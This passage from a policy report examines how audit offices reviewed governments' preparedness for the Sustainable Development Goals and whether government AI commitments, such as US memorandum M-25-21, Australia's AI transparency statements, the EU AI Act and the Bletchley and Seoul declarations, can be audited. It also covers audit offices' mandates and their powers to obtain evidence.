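These parts were probably left undone because they were harder. A committee can change its membership and calendar quickly, but aligning a national budget with 17 goals usually means somebody loses money. The pandemic, which fell in the middle of the period, probably slowed progress too.

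The audit deserves only part of the credit for what did change. Cabinet had created the committee in March 2017, before the audit, according to the Central Statistical Office's *Saint Lucia's Journey Towards the Achievement of the Sustainable Development Goals*. Its duties already included leading work on a roadmap. The United Nations Development Programme was also supporting the government's planning, and the statistical office lists the audit report, the rapid assessment and the roadmap together as products of that support. The quarterly meetings are more likely to be an effect of the audit, because the existing committee began holding them only afterwards.

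### How much the evidence proves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from auditors. The 65 per cent figure is what audit offices told IDI about their own governments. UN DESA's 2025 report relied on audit reports, a survey that 63 audit offices answered, and interviews. The listed interviewees all worked or had worked for an audit office or IDI, and none came from an audited ministry. A ministry official might have said that the new committee was coming anyway, or that the auditors had saved an idea the finance ministry was about to reject. IDI does quote a deputy minister from Indonesia's planning ministry, who said that the government needed the audit office's presence, but people rarely say otherwise in a publication of this kind.

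The offices had also chosen to take part. PASAI, the Pacific association of audit offices, records in *The Pacific Regional Report of the Cooperative Audit of Preparedness* that they signed up in 2016. IDI attributed the withdrawal of Hungary, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan to a lack of readiness in the country or the audit office, so some of the less promising cases dropped out. According to Guillán Montero and Le Blanc, audit offices were active in many of the countries that had championed the 2030 Agenda internationally, such as Indonesia and Colombia. Governments like these were more likely to act, with or without an audit.

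Neither IDI nor UN DESA compared the audited governments with similar governments that had no audit. That comparison matters because governments were under other pressures to do the same things. IDI took its three audit questions from the UN's guidelines for voluntary national reviews, so a government preparing a review already had much the same checklist. Many countries were not audited, so a comparison is possible in principle, but it would have to account for the likelihood that countries with keen audit offices also have keen governments.

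According to IDI's *Performance Audits of Preparedness to Implement the SDGs*, some offices also issued their report to the relevant authority but never released it to the public. Outsiders cannot check those findings, and journalists and campaigners cannot use them. It is unclear how these missing reports skew the overall picture, because an office might withhold a harsh report to avoid a quarrel or a poorly done one to avoid embarrassment.

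Some of these objections have decent replies. A follow-up audit provides evidence of what the government did, not just what it promised. In Saint Lucia, the office that made the recommendations also judged the result, but ministries' attendance at a quarterly meeting is a matter of record, and the auditors reported that three recommendations had made no progress. Indonesia's office planned to update its preparedness audit every six months, which would show whether reforms lasted. None of this would establish that an audit caused the reforms.

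Changes made during an audit are better evidence that the audit caused them. In Brazil, the auditors' question and the amendment to the bill came close together and concerned the same omission, so they are very likely related. The acceptance figures also leave out such changes, because auditors have no reason to recommend something that officials have already done. The 65 per cent acceptance rate may therefore miss some of the audits' influence, even if it exaggerates the rest.

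The audits also produced information that people could not count on getting elsewhere, and the value of that information depends less on whether a government responded. Governments write their own voluntary national reviews and have a strong incentive to make them flattering. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc argue that the audits filled a gap in information about institutions and about whether policies fit together. A Canadian civil society organisation followed up the audit with several requests for government documents, and Austrian groups used audit reports to press their government to act on the recommendations. In Palestine, the government took the auditors' recommendations into account when it revised its draft national review in 2018. But UN DESA concludes that governments and parliaments often make too little use of audit offices' work on the goals.

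UN DESA judges that many of the audits undoubtedly had effects and very likely helped many governments adjust sooner than they otherwise would have. The evidence supports this for a handful of countries, where auditors sped up or improved arrangements that a fairly willing government was already making. There is much less evidence that an audit led an unwilling government to act.

### From preparedness to results

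In 2019, 83 per cent of the offices that answered IDI's questionnaire planned to include audits of the goals' implementation in their annual programmes. By 2023, according to UN DESA, 43 per cent of 166 surveyed offices had done performance audits of how their governments were implementing the goals, and about 22 per cent had done audits to inform their country's reporting on the targets. IDI wrote a new model for auditing implementation.

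Costa Rica's office audited work on poverty reduction and then began six audits in fields such as health, transport and water. Brazil's office led an international audit of targets on oceans and land ecosystems. In March 2023 the Cayman Islands' auditor general published an assessment of performance on the eight goals most concerned with the environment, and the responsible ministry said it supported the report's aim (Radio Cayman, *Ministry acknowledges Auditor General report on CIG's progress*, 2023). Offices also continued to audit preparedness. In 2022 seven South American offices and Bogotá's examined how well governments had prepared to tackle poverty.

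The early audits also changed some of the audit offices. Saint Lucia's office used to recruit mainly for accounting skills and now also seeks people such as economists. India's office signed agreements with specialised institutions to get outside expertise. Audit offices in some developing countries, particularly small island states, told UN DESA that they found such expertise harder to get.

Implementation audits are harder, because missing data can stop auditors from answering their main question. No single audit covers a whole goal, and Guillán Montero and Le Blanc expected offices to have trouble combining separate audits in the same field into a message about progress.

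It is unclear whether better institutions have brought the goals any closer. The typical effects that audit offices reported to UN DESA include new laws and strategies, coordinating bodies, changes to budgets and procurement rules, and better monitoring, but not a fall in poverty or maternal deaths. An audit could have contributed to such a fall only if the new committee changed what ministries did and the changed policies worked. Saint Lucia's government presents *Saint Lucia's Voluntary National Review 2025* (2025) as evidence of its progress since 2019, but this is a self-assessment, and any progress could as easily have come from tourism or foreign aid as from the committee's work.

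An audit could do some harm. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc mention the risk that auditors who keep to strict methods will appear to endorse policies that need radical change. A government with a good plan, an active committee and complete statistics would pass most of a preparedness audit, even if its policies had no chance of meeting the goals.

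## Which government AI safety commitments can be audited

Government commitments on AI are spread across budget-office memoranda, an EU law, summit declarations, a treaty and the founding documents of testing bodies. Only some of these texts bind officials, and a government can rewrite several of them whenever it likes. Auditors of the Sustainable Development Goals often complained of weak criteria, but they all worked from the same text, which no government could edit.

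To use any of them, an auditor needs to know who must do what, by when, and what evidence would show failure.

This test does not cover promises by companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises are easily confused with the ones governments made at the same summit. An audit office reports on what the government does, so it could examine a ministry that had promised to check on the developers, but not the developers' own record.

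### Rules for governments' own use of AI

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Most of it urges federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, let affected people appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users.

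Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The rules exempt intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems and small, short pilot projects. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice after a written risk assessment. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and still applied to federal agencies in August 2026.

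Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* has a similar duty. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) runs the policy, which covers departments and most other central government bodies but not defence or the intelligence agencies. The current version took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the DTA's *Implementation*. Under the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, officials must finish an assessment before they deploy any in-scope use of AI. Under the DTA's *Appendix A*, a use is in scope if, for example, its failure could cause "more than insignificant harm" or the AI will materially influence administrative decisions. Agencies must begin these assessments by 15 December 2026 and have until 30 April 2027 to deal with the AI they already use.

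The EU's AI Act places legal duties on public bodies. Before first using certain kinds of high-risk AI, for instance to decide who receives a benefit, a public body will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and notify a national regulator of the result. This duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The delay covers fields including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line, so auditors in 2028 may find that the duties do not yet apply to older systems.

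### Declarations and a treaty

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. They agreed that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to cooperate in understanding the risks and to develop policies to deal with them, though they recognised that their approaches might differ.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in Seoul, where they said they intended to work with companies and others to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

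Later summits did not build much on this. The Paris statement, which Britain and the United States declined to sign, was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on access to AI and its benefits for development.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It will bind the states that ratify it once at least five have done so. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on those measures within two years of joining. Parties have a wide choice of measures and need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security.

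### Promises to oversee developers

Several governments have set up AI institutes to test advanced AI models. Britain's opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These institutes resemble laboratories more than regulators. They mostly test models that developers have agreed to let them test, and the British institute has no power to stop a release. Its founding paper tasked it with evaluating advanced AI systems, doing research and exchanging information, but didn't specify how many models it should test or set a deadline.

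Having a legal power does not commit a regulator to using it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, may fine them, but it would not break any commitment if it never fined anyone. By contrast, the Act required member states to name their enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025.

In Britain, the King's Speech of July 2024 announced that the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but gave no date. In the United States, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a new process that could influence how advanced AI is developed. Many of its details are confidential, so outsiders cannot test them.

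### How the commitments fare

The table applies the test to ten government commitments on AI and, for comparison, to one target from the Sustainable Development Goals.

| Commitment | Who must do what | By when | Evidence of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Each agency assesses its high-impact AI | Before deployment; existing uses by 3 April 2026 | A high-impact system running without a signed assessment | Passes |
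| Australian AI policy | Each agency assesses its in-scope AI | Before deployment; existing uses by 30 April 2027 | An in-scope system running without an assessment after the deadline | Passes |
| EU AI Act, public bodies | Each body assesses effects on fundamental rights | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | A covered system in use without an assessment | Passes, but not yet due |
| EU AI Act, member states | Each state names its enforcement authorities | 2 August 2025 | No authority named | Passes |
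| Bletchley Declaration | Signatories cooperate on frontier AI risks | No date | Hardly any | Fails |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Signatories work on thresholds for severe risk | Proposals hoped for before February 2025 | No work on proposals | Passes in part |
| Council of Europe convention | Each party adopts measures against AI risks and reports on them | Report within two years of joining | No measures or no report | Passes in part |
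| British AI institute | The institute tests advanced models | No date | No tests at all | Passes in part |
| European Commission's powers over developers | The Commission may investigate and fine | No date | None, because it need not act | Fails |
| British promise of legislation | The government seeks to legislate | No date | Hardly any | Fails |
| SDG target on maternal deaths | The world cuts deaths below 70 per 100,000 live births | 2030 | A higher global figure | Passes, except on who |

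For commitments in the rows marked "in part", an auditor could tell whether a government had done anything, but not whether it had done enough. Britain's AI institute, for instance, would meet its founding remit whether it tested two models a year or thirty.

The SDG target has a clear number and date, but the number is for the whole world, so no single government can be said to have missed it. Auditors therefore needed the national targets that governments were supposed to set for themselves. The rules on government use of AI name the responsible body precisely, but they require an assessment, whereas the SDG target requires fewer deaths. An agency could complete every assessment on time and still run a system that wrongly refused people benefits.

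### An assessment before use

An auditor checking an American agency could start with its inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to compile one every year and to provide information about any waivers. The auditor could then request the impact assessment for each high-impact use. The memorandum requires each assessment to cover the system's purpose, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and to include comments from a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment.

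An agency that commits to assessing an AI system before deployment has broken that commitment if the assessment is missing or was signed after the system went live. An auditor can check this without knowing how the system works, but judging the tests behind the assessment takes technical knowledge.

Journalists have already done a rough version of this check. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 2026 deadline for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, though some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice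 and Homeland Security had published no update. Auditors who can request the signed papers should find more failures like these than reporters can find in public documents.

A bigger difficulty for auditors is that each agency decides which of its AI uses are high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two of its uses as not high-impact, which removed the duties attached to them, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may have been sensible, since both of the Energy Department's uses were general office assistants. But an auditor who sampled only the high-impact list would miss any use that an agency had wrongly left off it, much as the boiler auditors would have missed the unregistered boilers if they had not visited the schools.

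The personnel office has since given agencies more reason to leave hiring tools off the list. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It argued that an official who independently reviews the data and reasoning supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without formally making the decision.

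M-25-21 leaves room for both views, because a use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight. An auditor could still look at what the officials do. If managers followed the AI's ranking in 196 of 200 sampled hiring decisions and spent about a minute on each file, the claim of independent review would look weak. The agency might reply that the ranking was good, so the auditor would also want to know what managers did when it was plainly wrong. Such a finding is easier to dispute than a missing signature, but performance auditors commonly make findings of this kind.

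### An acceptable level of risk

If ministers had gone further in Seoul and promised to "keep severe risks at an acceptable level", that commitment would have been much harder to audit than a duty to fill in an assessment. It would not specify which risks are severe, who decides what is acceptable, or whether a government fails when a risk exists or only when the harm occurs.

Auditors could not settle the matter by waiting for harm either. If the chance of an AI disaster were 1 in 10,000 each year, ten years would pass without one about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 in 100, which most people would presumably find unacceptable, ten years would still pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. An auditor could therefore infer very little from a decade without a disaster about which of these risks the country had faced. The auditor would need evidence about the risk itself,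 and specialists disagree about how to measure it.

A government could make an AI safety commitment auditable by breaking it into steps. It could name the capabilities it worries about, give one body the job of setting a threshold for each by a certain date, and state what that body will do if a model crosses one. An auditor could then check whether the body had set the thresholds, whether anyone had tested the models against them, and whether officials had acted on the results. The audit would show whether the government had done what it said it would do, but not whether the risk was acceptable.

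### Where the criteria can come from

When a government's commitment is vague, an auditor can look for criteria elsewhere. Law is the safest source, because a ministry cannot easily claim that it never accepted a legal duty. Once the AI Act's duties apply, they will give auditors in the EU firm criteria even where their governments have made no precise commitments about AI.

An auditor needs no outside standard to judge a government against its own plans when those plans set deadlines for specific actions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* to Australia's AI plan for the public service lists deliverables with dates, such as an updated policy and an impact assessment tool, both due in December 2025. The government also told each of the 104 bodies that must follow its policy to appoint a chief AI officer by 30 June 2026. A Department of Finance document shows that 37 of them had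 reported an appointment by 22 May.

Plans can also pair a vague aim with a firm deadline. In a later memorandum, OMB called for agencies to use language models that put accuracy and objectivity first. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies accordingly. An auditor could check whether they had done so without deciding what counts as objective.

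Professional standards are a third possible source of audit criteria. In January 2023, NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Some of its recommendations would make usable criteria, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and deciding and documenting how much risk to tolerate. But NIST leaves the amount to each organisation, so an auditor could not use the framework to determine what level of risk is acceptable. Its authority also depends on whether the government has adopted it. An American agency would find it hard to dismiss guidance from an American standards body, but a ministry elsewhere could fairly ask why the framework applies to it.

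As a last resort, auditors can develop criteria themselves. In 2021, after consulting experts from inside and outside government, the US audit office published a framework for auditing AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Such consultation makes criteria easier to defend, but it does not make them government commitments.

Criteria of this kind are the most likely to draw the objection that Indonesia's auditors faced over the Sustainable Development Goals, that auditors were straying into policy-making. If a government promised to cooperate on frontier risks and its auditors reported that it had failed to limit how capable models may be, the auditors would have invented that requirement themselves. Whether to set a limit is a political decision, and an elected government may have good reasons not to. Agreeing the criteria with the ministry beforehand helps, but a ministry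 that knows it will do badly has a strong incentive to refuse.

The objection is weaker against criteria about basic management. Auditors can check whether somebody is responsible for the Seoul promise, whether it has a budget, and whether officials can explain what the country contributed to the work on thresholds. These checks don't choose a policy for the government, because they cover what keeping any promise requires. Auditors took the same approach to the vaguer SDG targets in their preparedness audits.

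Auditors who checked only what a government had promised would reward vagueness, because the government that promised least would get the mildest report. They can partly avoid this by reporting the vagueness itself. For example, they could report that a ministry has not decided what it would count as a severe risk, a factual finding that would embarrass the ministry. The ministry may answer that it was vague on purpose. That answer is reasonable for the Bletchley Declaration, because its signatories openly left one another free to differ.

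### Australia's transparency statements

Australia requires central government agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. This requirement looks easy to audit because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* lists what each statement must contain, including whether the public may interact with the agency's AI, what safeguards protect people, and how the agency monitors its systems. Agencies must also review their statements at least once a year and show the date of the last update.

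Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, checked agencies' compliance six months after the requirement began in February 2025. They found 110 statements but no public list of the agencies that had to publish one, so it was unclear exactly which agencies were bound. The DTA considered 92 agencies bound and compliant, but the researchers identified 30 more bodies, possibly within the policy's scope, for which they could find no statement. The DTA has since set up a central register, as the researchers had recommended.

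Many statements complied but were uninformative. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the Standard and added nothing substantive. Five left it unclear whether the agency used AI, and 14 did not mention human oversight, including seven from agencies that used AI. The researchers also point out that neither the policy nor the Standard sets any consequence for agencies that fail to comply, and that courts are unlikely to enforce them.

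Ben Swift of the Australian National University runs a public tracker that saves a copy of every statement each day. Swift (2025), in *APS AI Tracker*, explains that the DTA publishes a model statement and that many agencies adopt it almost in full. By June 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, 112 of 126 agencies had published a statement, and the health department's contained no original wording. The copying has continued. APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data* counts 175 shared passages, and for 81 of them the tracker recorded one agency adding the wording and others following. The tracker cannot show who wrote a passage first, because agencies may also have copied from drafts that never appeared online.

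An agency that copies the sentence "we monitor our AI systems" may well monitor them, but an auditor who only compared the statement with the Standard would pass it whether or not the agency did. Auditors could instead treat the statement as a set of claims, as financial auditors treat a ministry's accounts, and ask for the evidence behind each one. The Department of Social Services, for example, states that a human checks all AI outputs before anyone acts on them. An auditor could choose a hundred outputs and ask who checked them. The APS AI Tracker's *Australian National Audit Office* page shows that the audit office's own statement also contains some template wording, so the office might want to check that statement first.

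Agencies can also change their statements, and some have removed earlier commitments. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* entry for April 2026 records that the department dropped a commitment that the public would not interact with a chatbot when contacting it. In October the department replaced a statement that it did not use AI for automated decision-making with one that it did not use AI to make final decisions. The October version adds that the department runs no AI service that deals directly with the public, so its practice may not have changed. But the department had replaced a promise about the future with a description of the present, which it can update the day it launches a chatbot. The tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* page shows that the broadcasting and telecoms regulator made a similar change in June, from a commitment not to plan AI in services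 that the public might interact with directly to a statement that it "does not currently deploy" such AI.

Other removals matter less than they seem to. The Department of Veterans' Affairs deleted its commitment to review its statement every year, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* page, but the Standard requires an annual review regardless. The Department of Social Services dropped a line about making efforts to protect the public from negative impacts, but the same revision added a table of the policy's requirements with due dates, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page. On balance, the revision helped auditors. The small Commonwealth Grants Commission promised in April to appoint a chief AI officer by July and confirmed on 1 July that it had one, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Commonwealth Grants Commission* page.

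AI models write the tracker's summaries of these changes, so an auditor would need to read the saved statements themselves. Without those copies, a department could remove an undertaking from its website and leave the public with nothing to compare. The auditor could check what the department was doing on a given date against the wording in force then, and report any later deletion with the reason the department gave. If the reason was that the department could no longer meet the undertaking, that would be more useful to parliament than another finding that the statement covered all the required headings.

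## Whether audit offices have the mandate and the access

An audit office needs legal authority to examine a subject and legal power to obtain the evidence. For example, an office may have the authority to audit how its government oversees AI developers but no right to see documents that the developers hold. Many offices also face limits on what they may publish, so auditors sometimes cannot tell parliament everything they found.

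### Opening an audit without being asked

In Britain, the United States and Australia, the audit office could start auditing its government's AI commitments without a new law. Britain's *National Audit Act 1983* lets the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which a department has used its resources. The Comptroller must "have regard to" proposals from the Public Accounts Committee but need not follow them. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the US audit office evaluates a government programme on the office's own initiative, on the order of either house of Congress, or at the request of a committee responsible for the programme.

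Australia's *Auditor-General Act 1997* gives the most freedom of the three. The Auditor-General may audit most government bodies "at any time" and is "not subject to direction from anyone" on whether or how to do so. The main exception is government-owned businesses, which the Auditor-General may audit only if a parliamentary committee asks.

The wording of each country's law affects which AI commitments its audit office can examine. A performance audit in Australia can cover "any aspect of the operations" of a public body, which would include a commitment that involved no spending. The British power concerns the use of resources, so a summit pledge on which officials spent a few weeks would give auditors little to examine. The American power covers a "program or activity the Government carries out under existing law". The work a federal agency does to honour a declaration like Bletchley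 would probably qualify, even though the declaration itself is not a law.

Offices without a mandate for performance audits could still check compliance with commitments that have become law. Once the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, a missing assessment will be a breach of the law that auditors can report in a compliance audit. Treaties can also provide a basis for audits. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc note that offices in Iceland, Poland, Estonia and Brazil, among others, have audited how governments carry out binding environmental agreements, which also supplied audit criteria. Auditors could use the Council of Europe's AI convention in the same way in countries that ratify it.

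An office with a wide mandate is limited more by time than by its mandate. Britain's National Audit Office published 61 value-for-money reports in 2025-26, with about 1,100 staff and a net cost of £110 million, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Those reports had to cover all of central government, so an audit of AI commitments would compete for time with audits of hospitals, defence and the asylum system.

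### Judging how a policy works but not whether it is right

The British Act does not entitle the Comptroller to question "the merits of the policy objectives" of an audited body. The National Audit Office argues in *The Comptroller and Auditor General powers* (2016) that this bar is vital to its independence. The Australian Act's definition of a performance audit has no such bar, but the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) explains in *Information-gathering, confidentiality and reporting* that the Auditor-General does not assess the relative merits of government policy decisions. The bar seems sensible for AI, because people disagree about whether governments should speed it up or slow it down, and an auditor who took a side would lose the other side's trust.

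Suppose a government promises that its AI institute will test the most capable models before release, by agreement with the developers. Auditors are allowed to ask how many of the released models the institute tested beforehand, whether the tests covered the dangers ministers named, and what officials did with the results, but not whether the government should have promised to license developers instead.

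It is harder to say whether auditors may criticise the reliance on voluntary agreement. If the government's objective is to reduce the risk from advanced models, voluntary testing is a means to that end, and auditors can examine whether it works. If the objective is "voluntary cooperation with developers", the same criticism becomes criticism of the policy itself. A government can therefore shield some choices from its auditors' criticism by writing the method into the objective. The auditors could still report, for example, that developers released ten models that year and let the institute test four of them first, and leave parliament to judge the policy.

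A government may also change the objective. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its auditors could have checked whether it still used the work it had paid for under the old emphasis, but they could not have objected to the new one.

Some offices, such as Colombia's and Poland's, are not allowed to make recommendations. This would matter little if an audit found that 12 of a ministry's 60 AI systems had no impact assessment, because the remedy is obvious. It would matter more if an audit found that three ministries shared responsibility for frontier models and none had a budget, since a government could fix that in several ways, or claim that it already had. The British Act provides only for reporting "the results" of an examination, yet the National Audit Office routinely makes recommendations. It reports that the government accepted 96 per cent of them, at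 least in part, in the six years to March 2025.

### What auditors can demand

Rules on access to evidence differ more between countries than rules on mandate. The U.S. rules are in a section of the U.S. Code titled *Availability of information and inspection of records*. The French financial appeal court's judgment in *Commune de Richwiller* (2025) quotes the article that gives the Cour des comptes its right of access.

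| Country | Evidence inside government | Evidence held by companies | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, performance audits | Documents "in the custody or under the control of" the audited body | Only what the audited body controls | Anything the body neither holds nor controls |
| United States | Agency records, through the courts if necessary | Only where a law or an agreement already gives access | No lawsuit over activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence |
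| Australia | Any information or document, from any "person" | The same, plus entry to contractors' premises | Laws that expressly exclude the power |
| France | All documents, data and data processing, of any kind | Whatever is necessary for the court's work, apparently whoever holds it | No legally protected secret is a ground for refusal |

The French wording suits AI fairly well. The right covers "traitements", the usual French legal term for data processing, so auditors could presumably ask to see a system running as well as its documentation.

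Australian auditors can read Cabinet papers, legal advice and classified documents, and agencies cannot black out passages they consider irrelevant. Cabinet papers could be especially useful for auditing a vague AI promise. A public pledge to "manage frontier risks" may rest on a submission in which officials told ministers what they expected to achieve, by when and at what cost, and auditors could judge the results against those expectations. But auditors cannot publish Cabinet deliberations if disclosure would be contrary to the public interest, so they might have to report that a ministry fell short of its own expectations without saying what those expectations were.

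The US audit office can sue for records that an agency withholds, but the process is slow. The head of the office first writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to reply. The office can then report the refusal to the President, Congress and others, and may sue after another 20 days. The President or the director of OMB can block the lawsuit by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the operations of government. The certificate can cover only certain records, chiefly internal deliberations and law enforcement files. OMB wrote the rules on federal agencies' use of AI, so its director could in principle keep auditors from records that show how well those rules work. But the director must sign the certificate in person and explain it fully to Congress, which would make it awkward to use one to conceal that an agency had not done an assessment.

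### AI bought from a supplier

A benefits agency might buy a tool to pick out claims for fraud checks. The agency would hold the contract, the invoices and its own impact assessment, while the supplier would hold the test results, the error rates for different groups of claimants and the record of changes to the model. Auditors with access only to the agency's records could confirm that an assessment exists, but might be unable to tell whether its figures are right.

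British auditors doing a performance audit could demand the supplier's test results only if the agency controlled them, for example through a contractual right to obtain them. Their powers are wider when they audit accounts. Under the *Comptroller and Auditor General* provision of a 2000 law, anyone who holds documents relating to a department's accounts must hand them over. Auditors could therefore find out from the supplier what the department had paid, but perhaps not how often the tool was wrong.

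American auditors can subpoena a company's records only if a law or the company's own agreement already gives them access, so without such a law, access depends on the contract there too. Congress has sometimes passed one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it let the audit office see the records of private companies that received federal help and interview their staff, according to the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers*. A similar law could cover every company that sells high-impact AI to the government.

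In Australia, a company that receives public money under a contract for a government purpose is a "Commonwealth partner". The Auditor-General may audit it without being invited, but only on how it pursues that purpose. For the fraud tool, this would cover the tests that the supplier ran for the agency but not its general safety practices. The rule also covers companies that receive the money indirectly, which matters because firms often build the AI tools they sell on another firm's model. It is less certain that the model's developer would count, since it may have signed only a standard licence with no connection to the government's purpose.

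Elsewhere, the simplest remedy is a contract clause that gives auditors the test results, model version history and incident log, and that also binds subcontractors. A government can insist on this before it signs, but afterwards the supplier has little reason to agree. Auditors of AI systems already in use may therefore be limited to whatever access a purchasing officer negotiated years earlier.

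Trade secrets have complicated publication even where auditors had full access. In 2018 Australia's audit office examined the army's A$1.3 billion purchase of Hawkei armoured vehicles from the defence company Thales. Australian law bars the Auditor-General from publishing information if the Attorney-General, a government minister, certifies that disclosure would be against the public interest, for instance because it would unfairly harm a company's commercial interests. Thales asked for such a certificate and got one. The published report drew no conclusion on whether the government had received value for money, as the Canberra Times reported in *Two agencies have flagged blocking content in audit reports*.

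Grant Hehir, then Auditor-General, told a hearing that the certificate had removed nothing the defence department had called a security risk, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Senate concerned about precedent set by ANAO report on Hawkei*. Parliament's public accounts committee reported on its inquiry in *Issuing of a Certificate under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997* (2019).

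The certificate in the Hawkei armoured vehicle case was the first in more than 20 years, according to the Canberra Times article *Auditor-General urges review after Porter's intervention on armoured vehicles*. The audit office had earlier told a parliamentary *Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997* that it had been able to "get its message across" without publishing sensitive details. The threat of a certificate may matter more than its use. About three years after the Hawkei case, officials in the health and defence portfolios asked Hehir to remove material from reports and signalled that they might seek a certificate. Hehir adjusted the text because the changes did not affect the overall findings, the Canberra Times reported in *More government agencies seek to suppress audit reports*.

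An AI supplier could make the same argument as Thales. If an audit showed that a fraud tool wrongly flagged one honest claimant in ten, publishing that figure would hurt the supplier's sales to other governments. The harm might not be unfair, since the figure would be true and the public had paid for the tool. In Australia, however, the Attorney-General could decide that it was unfair, and the Auditor-General could then not give the figure even to a parliamentary committee in private. The prime minister and the responsible ministers may still receive the full report. In the United States, the audit office must keep agency records as confidential as the agency does, but the law on its access to records does not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress.

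### Defence and intelligence

Several of the commitments exempt some or all military and intelligence uses of AI, so auditors often have no commitment to audit against in those areas. An auditor could still check how a government applies the exemption, for example whether a defence ministry has classed an ordinary recruitment tool as a national security system.

Defence secrecy does not in itself keep auditors out. Australia's audit office reviewed the country's largest military purchases every year for 18 years, as the current Auditor-General recounts in *Briefing on Senate resolution requesting the ANAO reinstate the Defence Major Projects Report* (McLiesh, 2026).

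Parliament's public accounts committee commissioned the report and approved its guidelines. The defence department filled in a data sheet for each project, covering its scope, schedule, cost and risks. The auditors then checked the sheets and analysed trends across projects. They gave limited rather than reasonable assurance, and they qualified their opinion eight times because of weaknesses in the department's systems or information. The first edition covered nine projects, and later ones covered about twenty.

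The department gave the auditors all the information they needed, including classified material. But from the 2021–22 edition onwards it withheld some details from publication, such as milestones and forecast delivery dates, because it judged that releasing them could damage national security. This affected 4 of 21 projects that year, 12 of 20 the next year and 20 of 21 in 2023–24. The auditors could still check the project sheets, but readers could no longer see which of those projects were late. The audit office attached a warning to each of these reports.

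In December 2025 McLiesh advised the committee that the report was no longer fit for purpose, and the committee stopped requesting it. The Senate then asked her to bring it back, but she declined and pointed to a new performance audit of how the department manages its investment priorities, using data from more than 100 investments. The audit will offer reasonable assurance, and the Auditor-General rather than the department will decide what it discloses, subject to the same rules on sensitive information as in the Hawkei case. McLiesh added that the department found performance audits more useful for improving its work than the yearly report. The department had an obvious interest in ending a yearly list of its delays, but performance audits are hardly easier on it, so this view may well be sincere.

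If a defence ministry agreed to yearly reporting on its AI systems, the Australian experience suggests that auditors should insist on a performance audit rather than only check the ministry's own statement. Otherwise the ministry could comply with every request for evidence and still remove the substance from the published report. If the ministry had a hundred systems, the auditors could publish totals, such as the share with a completed legal review, without identifying any of them, but if it had only three, a total might reveal too much.

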